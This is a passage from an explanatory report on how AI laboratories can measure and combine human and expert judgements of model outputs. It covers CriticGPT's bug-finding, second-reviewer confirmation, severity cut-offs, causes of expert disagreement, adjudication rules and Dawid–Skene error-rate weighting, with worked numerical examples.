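Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, which gave the researchers a list of known errors. Other contractors reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did.

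Both models also invented more bugs and nitpicked more than the contractors did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. Even so, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a bug that did not exist.

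CriticGPT could be set to favour longer or shorter lists of problems. With longer lists, it caught more real bugs but also made more false claims, much like a reviewer who lowers the threshold for reporting a problem. The training itself also seems to have improved detection, since CriticGPT caught a larger share of the bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were correct.

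CriticGPT was also the AI critic that checked the "flawless" ChatGPT answers in the opening section, most of which were not code. Contractors confirmed a substantial problem in only 24% of the answers it flagged. In the other 76%, the critic may have invented the problem or found one too small to matter, or the contractor may have failed to recognise a real one. A laboratory that treated every flag as an error would have counted about four times as many wrong answers as the contractors confirmed.

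The usefulness of a critic's list also depends on how well the critic finds flaws. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The researchers had obtained the solutions by having ChatGPT attempt each problem many times. An early critic could not find the bugs in these solutions and did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy.

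### One reviewer lists, another confirms

If listing flaws produces too many objections, a second reviewer can check them. The first reviewer can then report even doubtful flaws, because the second will remove the unfounded ones. Checking an objection is also easier than finding one, just as testing whether a program fails on an empty list takes less work than searching for an input that breaks it.

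In the invented example, the flaw-listing panel objected to 150 wrong outputs and 136 right ones. Suppose a second reviewer reads those 286 outputs and confirms 90% of the objections to wrong outputs and 20% of the objections to right ones. That leaves objections to 135 wrong outputs and 27 right ones. Together, the panel and the second reviewer catch 67.5% of the wrong outputs and object to 3.4% of the right ones, and both rates are better than those of the panel that judged the whole. The sensitivity index rises from 1.6 to about 2.3.

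#### The JuICE benchmark

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors, used this procedure to build its reference labels. It contains 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers read each text independently, highlighted anything that seemed wrong, explained why, and rated its importance as high, medium or low. Two language models did the same task. Each native speaker then checked the other's findings and the models'. A flaw entered the benchmark only if every human who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 flaws.

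Checkers agreed with 64% to 87% of the flaws people found, depending on the country and language, and with 84% to 93% of those the models found. The models concentrated on errors that are easy to verify, such as misused words and false facts, so the higher agreement does not show that they were better reviewers. People more often reported errors that need interpretation, which made up 46.5% of their findings, compared with 24% and 39% for the two models. One example is a story in which the scent of jasmine suggests peace, when many Indonesian readers would associate it with death and spirits.

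Similarly, across countries, agreement on human findings was lowest for the American texts, where about 70% of those findings were interpretive, and highest for the texts in Bengali, where 36% were. Requiring every checker to agree will therefore tend to remove subtle flaws along with imaginary ones. *JuICE* describes its labels as conservative for this reason, and they are more reliable for identifying real errors than for counting all the errors in the texts.

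#### Where confirmation fails

The second reviewer may defer to the first. If the second reviewer confirmed 80% of the mistaken objections in the example, 109 correct outputs would stay labeled "wrong", nearly three times as many as when the panel judged the whole. Google's translators left some randomly planted error marks in place, so reviewers will probably defer sometimes even when the objection makes no sense. A laboratory can measure this deference by adding a few invented flaws to the list.

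Confirmation also can't recover errors the first reviewer missed, so in the example the laboratory will count the 50 wrong outputs that drew no objection as right. *JuICE* reduced this problem by combining the lists of two people and two models before anyone checked them. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) tested for the problem directly, with annotators who started from error marks made by software. Some translations contained errors added on purpose that the software had left unmarked, so an annotator who checked only the existing marks would miss them.

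### When a minor flaw makes an approval false

A confirmed flaw can still be too small to matter. McAleese and colleagues asked separately whether a critique had missed any severe problem, whether it contained a "nitpick" and whether it contained a "fake problem". Reviewers who confirm flaws should make the same distinctions, because a nitpick is a real flaw but may not be serious enough to make an output wrong under the laboratory's standard.

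The choice of which flaws count can change the results more than any difference between raters. Suppose raters review 1,000 outputs. They approve 20 of the 100 with a serious flaw, 210 of the 300 with only minor flaws and 540 of the 600 with none.

| | Only serious flaws count | Any flaw counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 20 | 230 |
| False approval rate | 20% | 57.5% |
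| Wrong share of approvals | 2.6% | 30% |

If the raters were told to approve anything good enough to use, most of those 230 approvals were correct under those instructions. A panel that lists every flaw and calls each flawed output wrong then measures the difference between the two sets of instructions as well as the raters' mistakes. The cut-off doesn't always matter this much, as METR found when it replaced its maintainers' merge decisions with a more lenient 80% standard, but a laboratory can't know in advance whether it will.

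Real flaws vary in severity. Popov and colleagues replaced the usual major and minor categories with five levels, from errors that severely distort the meaning to ones a native speaker might overlook. Their translators found 0.75 errors per segment at the most serious level, 1.74 across the top two levels and 4.66 in all. In *JuICE*, people initially reported 2.26 flaws per text but rated only 0.60 per text as highly important.

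One way to set the line is to add up weighted errors. Freitag and colleagues counted a major error as five points, a minor one as one point and a minor punctuation error as a tenth of a point. They judged severity by consequences, so a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma" would count as major because it changes the meaning. They chose the weight of five because it gave stable rankings that still separated the translation systems. Under this scheme, five clumsy phrases count as much as one serious mistranslation. That may be reasonable for ranking systems, but it is a poor test of whether an approval was false, because a medical answer with five awkward sentences is still usable and would score the same as one with a dangerous tenfold error in the dose.

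A stricter approach is to require both a good overall score and no marked errors. WMT (2026) did this for a task in which software had to predict whether a translation needed any correction, counting a translation as error-free only if annotators scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. One translation in the study by Kocmi and colleagues would pass on score alone but fail the combined rule, because the annotator marked a missing speaker's label but still gave the translation 86%. The combined rule suits a publisher who wants to skip proofreading, but it would make raters who were looking for serious mistakes seem careless.

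A panel can record every flaw with its severity, then answer the same question the raters were asked, worded the same way. The laboratory should calculate its main false approval rate from that answer, and can use the list of flaws to show how the rate changes with a stricter or more lenient cut-off. It needs to choose the main cut-off before it sees the grades, especially when it compares two models. If training removes serious flaws but adds minor ones, the choice of cut-off may determine whether the model appears to have improved or declined.

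## How much experts disagree, and why

Even specialists who answer the same question with the same cut-off can give different grades. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured this with three certified psychiatrists and 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, such as one from a man whose drinking was affecting his work. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric (the written scoring guide) and discussing where their scores differed. Each then rated every answer alone, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which of four models had written it.

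The pooled intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The correlation did not exceed 0.30 for any of the eight qualities rated. It was lowest, at 0.09, for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covered whether an answer made clear what an AI cannot do and recommended professional help when necessary.

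The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers about suicide or hallucinations, 0.57 on self-harm, and 0.46 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26) but small, so the danger of a subject explains little of the low overall agreement. Clinicians who rated diabetes advice in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) also had a single-rater correlation of 0.27 for overall quality.

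Physicians agree much more when the answers are short and factual. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions, each with one missing term. They marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Depending on the model, pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.66.

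The graders reached this agreement without discussion or a practice session, but they could see the official answer. They agreed far less on how difficult each question was. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders, was only 0.21. The agreement figures also leave out abstentions, which were more common on harder questions.

### Agreement outside medicine

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI work with a human expert's work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The graders came from the relevant occupation, did not see who had produced each piece, and took over an hour per comparison on average. Their agreement was 70.8%, with half credit when one grader chose a winner and the other called a tie. Guessing would score at least 50% on this measure.

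Other experts then examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work over the human's. The form described this choice as disagreeing with the original grader, so these experts presumably knew the earlier verdict, and anchoring on it may have lowered the figure.

Agreement also depends on what graders judge. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests AI on research-level mathematics, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained faulty logic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the scientists agreed 87.6% of the time on whether an AI's criticism of a paper was correct, and 59.3% of the time on how significant it was.

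Scores alone rarely show why experts disagree. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 for how well a credit-scoring system's documentation complied with one article of an AI regulation. The expert who gave the 1 may have misread a sentence, graded more strictly, interpreted the question differently, lacked a relevant fact, or had a different view of what the law requires.

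### Slips and differences in strictness

A slip is a grade the expert would not give again, for example because they were tired or skipped a line. A laboratory can find slips by giving the expert the same output some weeks later without mentioning the repeat. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time.

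Having experts grade the same outputs twice also shows how much of their disagreement slips can explain. If slips were the only cause, experts would agree with each other about as often as with themselves. So if they repeat their own grade on 85% of outputs but match a colleague on only 70%, the disagreement must have another cause as well. Jafari and colleagues collected one rating per answer from each psychiatrist, so they could not measure slips.

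Some experts grade more strictly than others, which produces a consistent gap between their average grades on the same outputs. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged, possibly because they were stricter than the earlier reviewers. If experts differ only in strictness, subtracting each expert's average from their grades removes the disagreement.

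HealthBench is a collection of AI answers to health questions that physicians marked against written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, while differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%.

The remaining 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as inconsistency between or within physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model had no term for the individual answer. They treat all of it as inconsistency, which is too pessimistic. The physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time. If two physicians each said yes at random at that rate, they would disagree on about 35% of cases, but the observed rate was 22.5%.

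The psychiatrists differed more in strictness. On average, Expert A gave 4.19 and Expert C gave 3.64. Subtracting those averages would not have removed the disagreement, because C scored answers 1.2 points lower than A on empathy but about 0.4 points higher on the two harm scales, where the published rubric defines 5 as no harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw more harm, which contradicts that rubric. Either C found the answers safe but lacking in empathy, or someone read the harm scales backwards.

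### Unclear tasks and missing information

If the task is unclear, experts may be answering different questions. A laboratory can test for this by asking each expert to restate what they were judging, or by rewriting the question and checking whether they disagree less. Vague instructions were probably not the main cause of disagreement in *GDPval*, because graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. The graders often considered style and formatting as well as correctness, so they could disagree even when the task was clear.

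Experts can also disagree because they lack a fact they need, even when they understand the question. In *IMProofBench*, a second grader sometimes marked a proof wrong because they had not heard of a theorem it cited. Showing them the theorem should settle such cases. The psychiatrists all lacked details about the users, and nobody could supply them because the users were invented. Expert B explained that each rater has to picture the person receiving the answer: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

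HealthBench shows roughly how much these two problems matter together. Physicians had separately labelled some of the health questions by kind of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well. But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody tested whether adding the missing context would reduce it.

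### Different professional principles

Some experts disagree because they want different things from a good answer. Their disagreement should persist when they grade the output again, and when everyone has the same facts and interprets the question the same way. When they explain their grades, they will also disagree about what should count.

The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries are the clearest example. Expert C gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A rated 4. In interviews after the grading, C reported giving high marks only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A accepted an answer if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

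Explanations given afterwards can be unreliable. Wu found that people defended choices they had not made. But C's explanation fits the scores closely, and random slips are very unlikely to have produced such a regular pattern.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Researchers often deal with disagreement by averaging several experts' ratings. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

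R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the psychiatrists, r is 0.269 and k is 3, so R is 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, which matches the value that Jafari and colleagues report for the three-person average. The formula also predicts the reliability of larger panels:

| Psychiatrists averaged | All ratings pooled | Boundaries only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

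Averaging removes much of the error from slips because accidental high scores tend to offset accidental low ones. If slips typically shift a rating by 0.6 points, the average of nine experts' ratings is typically off by only 0.2 points.

Differences of principle, however, do not average out as a panel grows. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's view of boundaries and half share C's. If A rates an answer 4 and C rates it 2, a balanced panel averages 3, whether it has two members or 200. The rubric defines a 3 as an answer that has a partial disclaimer and is still somewhat too directive, which may not be what either expert thinks.

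The formula would still give the large panel a high reliability. It treats the experts as a random sample from some pool and estimates how closely another sample's average would match theirs. A reliability of 0.90 would therefore show that the 3 is repeatable, but not that it is right. If the laboratory recruited mostly from a clinic where people think like C, the average would move toward 2 and could be just as repeatable.

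The formula also helps when comparing studies, because some report only the reliability of an average. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) gives values of 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five experts. The formula puts a single expert's reliability at about 0.37 to 0.76, which is still higher than the psychiatrists' 0.27, but by a smaller margin than the averaged values.

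### No correct grade, or a poor rubric?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement reflects different but legitimate clinical philosophies, and that further calibration would not resolve it. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The regular gaps between the psychiatrists, the reasons they gave, and how much they disagreed even after practising together all support this view.

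The rubric may also explain the disagreement. For boundaries, a score of 2 meant that the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant that the answer stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the grade on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral.

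Two separate questions would have let them record the same facts. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but the laboratory could set a policy on that in advance.

Agreement can be much higher when the questions are more specific, even on suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each conversation. The alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the psychiatrists' pooled ratings.

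The form may not fully explain the clinicians' agreement. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and they received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. Even with the form, the most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was a sharp one, between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". One harmful item was enough to give the chatbot the worst rating for that aspect of safety, so two clinicians who differed on a single item could give opposite ratings.

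A detailed rubric can also hide differences of principle, because it settles in advance the questions on which graders would differ. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 exam answers. They agreed where the rules specified how to score both parts of an answer, but split between two coherent interpretations where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner. Rules for scoring the reasoning might have made their scores match without changing their views.

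Agreement also depends on which experts are chosen. Jafari and colleagues deliberately selected psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients, so a more uniform panel would probably have agreed more. Because the panel had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we also can't tell whether a disagreement came from a school of thought or from one person's habits. Experts in the right field can still disagree, as graders from the relevant occupations did in *GDPval*.

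The intraclass correlation can also be low because all the outputs are about equally good, even if the experts grade them carefully. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 points, yet the correlation was −0.15, which can happen in a small sample when the outputs barely differ. A lack of variation among the outputs may also have lowered the psychiatrists' figures, since they gave most qualities average scores between 3.5 and 4.5. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, by contrast, used the best, middle and worst ratings fairly evenly.

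A laboratory could test these explanations on a modest sample that includes clearly good and clearly bad answers. It would split any rubric item that combines two criteria, recruit at least two experts from each school of thought, and have everyone grade some answers twice. If the experts repeat their own grades and agree with colleagues from the same school, but the schools still differ on the split items, they probably disagree on principle. If the disagreement mostly disappears once the items are split, the rubric was the main problem.

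## Turning several expert grades into one label

When experts give the same output different grades, the laboratory needs an adjudication rule to turn those grades into one reference label for scoring the first-round raters. The laboratory can call an output wrong if any expert objects, if most object, or only if all of them do. It can also ask a senior expert to settle disagreements, have the panel discuss each case until everyone agrees, or give more weight to the experts who seem most accurate. Some researchers keep all the grades instead of choosing one label.

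### Three results from the same grades

Suppose three experts re-grade 100 outputs that raters approved from Model A, and another 100 from Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No expert objects | 60 | 70 |
| One objects | 20 | 4 |
| Two object | 12 | 10 |
| All three object | 8 | 16 |
| **Wrong share of approvals if:** | | |
| one objection is enough | 40% | 30% |
| a majority must object | 20% | 26% |
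| all three must object | 8% | 16% |

For Model A, the share of approvals that are wrong is 40%, 20% or 8%, depending on the rule for combining the experts' grades, even though the grades themselves stay the same. Model B looks better if one objection is enough to count an approval as wrong, but Model A looks better under the other two rules.

It is possible that none of these figures is right. Suppose each expert objects to 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that 20% of the approved outputs really are wrong:

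| Rule | Wrong outputs labelled wrong | Right outputs labelled wrong | Measured wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 94% | 14% | 30% |
| Majority | 65% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Unanimity | 22% | 0.01% | 4% |

The majority rule removes nearly all the mistaken objections, but it catches hardly more errors than a single expert would. A majority vote will therefore make the raters look too good if experts mostly overlook flaws, while counting every objection will make the raters look too bad if experts mostly invent them. Control items can show which mistake is more common.

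Counting every objection also makes the result depend on the size of the panel. With five such experts instead of three, the measured share would rise from 30% to 38%. A laboratory that enlarges its panel between evaluating two models could therefore mistake this increase for a decline in quality.

*JuICE* requires graders to be unanimous, which gives a list of errors that few people would dispute. Such a list is useful for training reviewers or building control items.

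### The strictest of three reviewers

OpenAI used the strictest rule to build SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study. It was drawn from the larger SWE-bench, where some problem descriptions were too vague and some tests rejected valid solutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers experienced in Python checked 1,699 of the problems. Three developers graded each problem for both faults from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant the problem was unfit for use.

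OpenAI then kept the most severe of the three grades. A problem that two developers rated 0 and one rated 2 therefore counted as a 2, and OpenAI removed it. Descriptions caused 38.3% of the problems to fail and tests caused 61.1% to fail, with some problems failing on both. Including those with other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems. About 540 remained, and the final benchmark contains 500 of them.

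OpenAI acknowledged that the rule probably removed too many problems, but accepted this to have more confidence in the rest. That was sensible for building a test, because discarding a sound problem does little harm when enough others remain. But the 68.3% removal rate is a poor estimate of how many SWE-bench problems were faulty. If each developer wrongly rejected 10% of sound problems, independently of the others, the three together would reject 27% of them. The rule also can't remove a faulty problem when all three developers miss the fault, and later audits did find faulty problems in the set.

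### A senior tie-breaker

In medicine, two graders often work separately and a third, usually more senior, decides the cases they disagree on. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) lists this as one of three common methods, along with majority vote and discussion to consensus.

If the third grader applies the same standard and doesn't see the first two grades, the result is the same as a majority vote of three but takes fewer gradings. Two of Model A's experts would differ on about 21 of the 100 outputs, so the panel would need about 221 gradings instead of 300.

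The senior expert has much more power if three colleagues grade everything first and pass on all their disagreements. For Model A, they disagree on 32 outputs. A very lenient senior would approve all 32 and put the share of wrong outputs at 8%, while a very strict one would reject them all and put it at 40%. The published figure would then mostly reflect one person's standard. As in any review limited to disagreements, the senior would also never see an output that the others wrongly agreed on.

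### Discussion against majority vote in eye images

Krause and colleagues compared majority vote with discussion as ways to combine experts' grades of retinal photographs. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the most advanced stage. Early signs can be tiny, such as a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a vessel that a grader can easily miss or mistake for a speck of dust on the lens.

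Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 usable photographs independently. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they agreed on one grade. Individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of the cases that were moderate or worse by that consensus. Their majority vote had found 88%, missing 25 of 210 cases, and had wrongly flagged ten of the other photographs.

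Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, and in 97 of them it raised the severity. This would be expected if specialists mostly erred by overlooking lesions, because a colleague who had noticed one could point to it. A comparison with three general ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs offers some support for this explanation. Their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist who reviewed those cases attributed 36% of them to missed microaneurysms and 20% to confusion over image artifacts, both mistakes that a second look at the image can often settle.

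However, the comparison assumes that the discussion reached the right answer. The same three specialists produced both the majority vote and the consensus, and the researchers scored the vote against the consensus, so the vote could never have come out ahead. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different adjudication groups as a next step. A smaller problem is that each specialist helped set the standard used to score their own grades. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) avoids this with a leave-one-out comparison, which excludes each dermatologist's own diagnosis from the reference used to score that dermatologist.

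As they talked, the specialists also resolved many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions, because they had started with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began. All three said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Refining definitions this way in a re-grading panel can be unfair to the raters, who are then scored by definitions that did not exist when they graded. The laboratory can have the panel settle its definitions on a separate practice set, or have the raters grade again under the new ones.

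The measured improvement in the researchers' AI grader also depended on whether the reference was the majority vote or the consensus. The grader's area under the curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the consensus. Because discussion is expensive, Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 of the development images, a number equal to about 0.2% of the training set. They used those images to choose the model's settings and did not change the training labels.

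### Why agreement after discussion proves little

A panel that talks until it agrees ends in perfect agreement, whether its members corrected each other's mistakes or just got tired of arguing. A high kappa calculated after the discussion therefore shows that the panel followed the procedure, not that the labels are reliable.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, report each stage separately, so the difference is visible. Three security specialists labelled 240 web requests, most of them attacks, as reference data for testing language models. The weighted kappas below, which penalise small disagreements less than large ones, show how the specialists' agreement changed on the scale for understanding an attack's intent.

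| Stage | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Separate grading | 0.22–0.41 |
| Grading again with fixed examples for each score | 0.53–0.65 |
| After feedback and discussion | 0.93–0.97 |

Sun and colleagues present the last row as a description of convergence, not as evidence of reliability. Read alone, it would suggest that the specialists found the task easy. For evidence of reliability, they had a fourth expert re-verify 200 of the entries. The expert's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.854 with the settled labels on the intent scale and a weighted kappa of 0.82 for attack severity.

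This is better evidence because the fourth expert had no part in the compromise. It is strongest when such an expert grades without seeing the settled labels, since seeing them can pull the new grades toward them and raise the agreement. The correlation on the intent scale was weaker for disguised attacks (0.726) than for plain ones (0.865). Even a perfect match would show only that another expert reaches the same labels, and all four could be making the same mistake.

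A more demanding check is to have two panels discuss the same cases separately, as researchers have done with grant applications. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*. Discussion raised agreement within each group, but agreement between groups did not improve and often fell. They warn that discussion can create "a false sense of reliability". If discussion had been leading each group to the right answer, agreement between groups should have risen.

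Some people consider convergence more informative than this. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* (2025) reports that people classifying research papers agreed on 45% of judgements before discussion and 88% afterwards. The paper attributes the rise to corrected mistakes and misreadings, and notes that some real disagreements survived. That explanation is plausible for questions whose answer is in the text, because one reader can show another the relevant sentence. Grant reviewers can't do this when they disagree about how promising a project is. Discussion is therefore likely to help experts more when they grade a program that crashes than when they grade an essay that some of them find unhelpful.

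#### Which way discussions move

Discussion can also pull the final label toward the lowest grade. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated the strength of studies on pandemic policies, first alone and then together. Their separate overall ratings hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16. The consensus matched the lowest of the separate ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six.

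The paper concludes that discussion is better at identifying problems. Krause's specialists also moved mostly toward greater severity, and a reviewer who has found a real flaw should be able to persuade the others. But a weak objection may also prevail, because a critic usually has something specific to say and a colleague who found nothing wrong has little to say in reply. If three quarters of Model A's 32 disputed outputs were decided in the objectors' favor, the share of outputs labeled wrong would be 32%, closer to the result of counting every objection than to the result of a majority vote. A laboratory can test whether its discussions are too harsh by including sound control items and counting how many the discussion leads the panel to reject.

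### When the senior member decides

A discussion may also end in agreement because people defer to the most senior person present. The laboratory then has only one independent opinion, though it paid for three. The averaged ratings of Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists were roughly twice as reliable as a single rating. That gain would have disappeared if two of them had adopted the third's view.

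Research on group decisions gives some reason to expect this. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, cite studies in which people judged a speaker's credibility by their status. They tested anonymity as a possible remedy at a 2022 conference on artificial intelligence, where reviewers discussed papers in a typed forum. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see each other's names.

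Junior reviewers wrote about as much in named discussions as in anonymous ones, averaging 0.57 and 0.58 posts per assigned paper, so there was little sign that being named silenced them. Senior reviewers wrote more when anonymous, averaging 0.49 posts compared with 0.40. Considering participation, politeness, the influence of seniority on decisions and reviewers' own experiences together, Rastogi and colleagues found small differences in favour of anonymity.

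Who speaks first seems to have little effect on the outcome, at least in written discussions. In a trial covering 1,544 borderline papers, Stelmakh and colleagues asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open each discussion, and found no evidence that the opener's view influenced the final decisions. Those reviewers could not see each other's names, had already submitted written reviews, and could reply in their own time. Three colleagues in a meeting room, one of whom supervises the other two, have none of these protections.

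A laboratory can copy those conditions by collecting grades first and holding the discussion in writing under pseudonyms. It can also check afterwards whether one expert dominated by looking at the outputs on which each expert initially disagreed with all the others. If the panel usually adopts the senior member's grade in such cases but rarely adopts anyone else's, either the senior member knows more or the others are deferring. Control items known to be flawed or sound can help distinguish these explanations, because a deferential group will follow the senior member even when that member is wrong.

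### Weighting experts by their estimated errors

A majority vote treats every expert alike, although some are more accurate and some object more readily. If the laboratory knew each expert's error rates, it could use them to work out how likely an output is to be wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily to re-grading. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, and three graders object at these rates:

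| | Objects to wrong outputs | Objects to right outputs | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 75% | 40% | wrong |
| Second grader | 65% | 30% | wrong |
| Third grader | 90% | 20% | right |

A majority vote would label the output wrong. To weigh the evidence properly, one multiplies the share of outputs of each type by the chance that such an output would receive exactly these three verdicts:

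wrong: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

right: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the output is wrong is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. The first two graders often object to correct outputs, so their objections are only weak evidence of an error. The third grader rarely misses an error, so that grader's approval is strong evidence that the output is correct.

This method favours graders whose votes are informative, as well as those who are accurate. A very strict grader can still provide useful information, because their approval is strong evidence that an output is right. If a grader objects to 90% of outputs whether they are right or wrong, their vote provides no information and the method gives it no weight.

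#### The Dawid and Skene method

The experts' error rates are usually unknown, because measuring them would require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both from the grades alone. They designed the method for cases where several doctors had taken the same patient's history. It starts with rough labels, then alternates between improving the error rates and improving the labels.

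Suppose Model A's three experts are Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann made 14 of the 20 lone objections, and Ben and Cara made three each. Of the 12 outputs with two objections, Ben and Cara both objected to ten, Ann and Ben to one, and Ann and Cara to one.

The laboratory first takes the majority vote as the provisional label, which marks 20 outputs as wrong and 80 as right. It then compares each expert's grades with those labels. Ann objected to 10 of the 20 wrong outputs (50%) and 14 of the 80 right ones (17.5%). Ben and Cara each objected to 19 of the 20 wrong outputs (95%) and 3 of the 80 right ones (about 4%).

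With these rates, the laboratory recalculates the probability that each output is wrong, just as in the example above:

| Who objected | Majority label | Probability of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cara | wrong | 99% |
| Ann and one other | wrong | 48% |
| Ben or Cara alone | right | 17% |
| Ann alone | right | 0.2% |

The laboratory then re-estimates the error rates, counting an output with a 48% probability of being wrong as 0.48 of a wrong output and 0.52 of a right one. It repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a widely available version of the method, describes the same two alternating steps.

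The method assumes that, given the true label, the experts err independently. If an output is wrong, for example, it assumes that Cara is no more likely to miss the flaw when Ben has missed it. When graders tend to make the same mistakes, the method underestimates their error rates, as Torrance (1994) found.

The calculation gives Ann's 14 lone objections almost no weight because Ben and Cara did not share them. That is right if Ann is careless. But if she is the only one of the three who knows a certain field, those objections may be the most valuable grades in the set. No one can tell which is true from the grades alone, so someone has to examine a few of her objections.

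Small panels also give imprecise error rates. Ann's 50% is based on 20 outputs, so even if the correct labels for those outputs were certain, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 70%. Passonneau and Carpenter had far more data when they applied the method to the meanings of 45 English words. Up to 25 crowd workers labelled each sentence, and for 42 of the words, the method assigned a probability above 99% to at least 80% of the labels. These probabilities are only as trustworthy as the assumption behind them, but they let researchers set aside the doubtful cases.

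### Keeping the whole distribution

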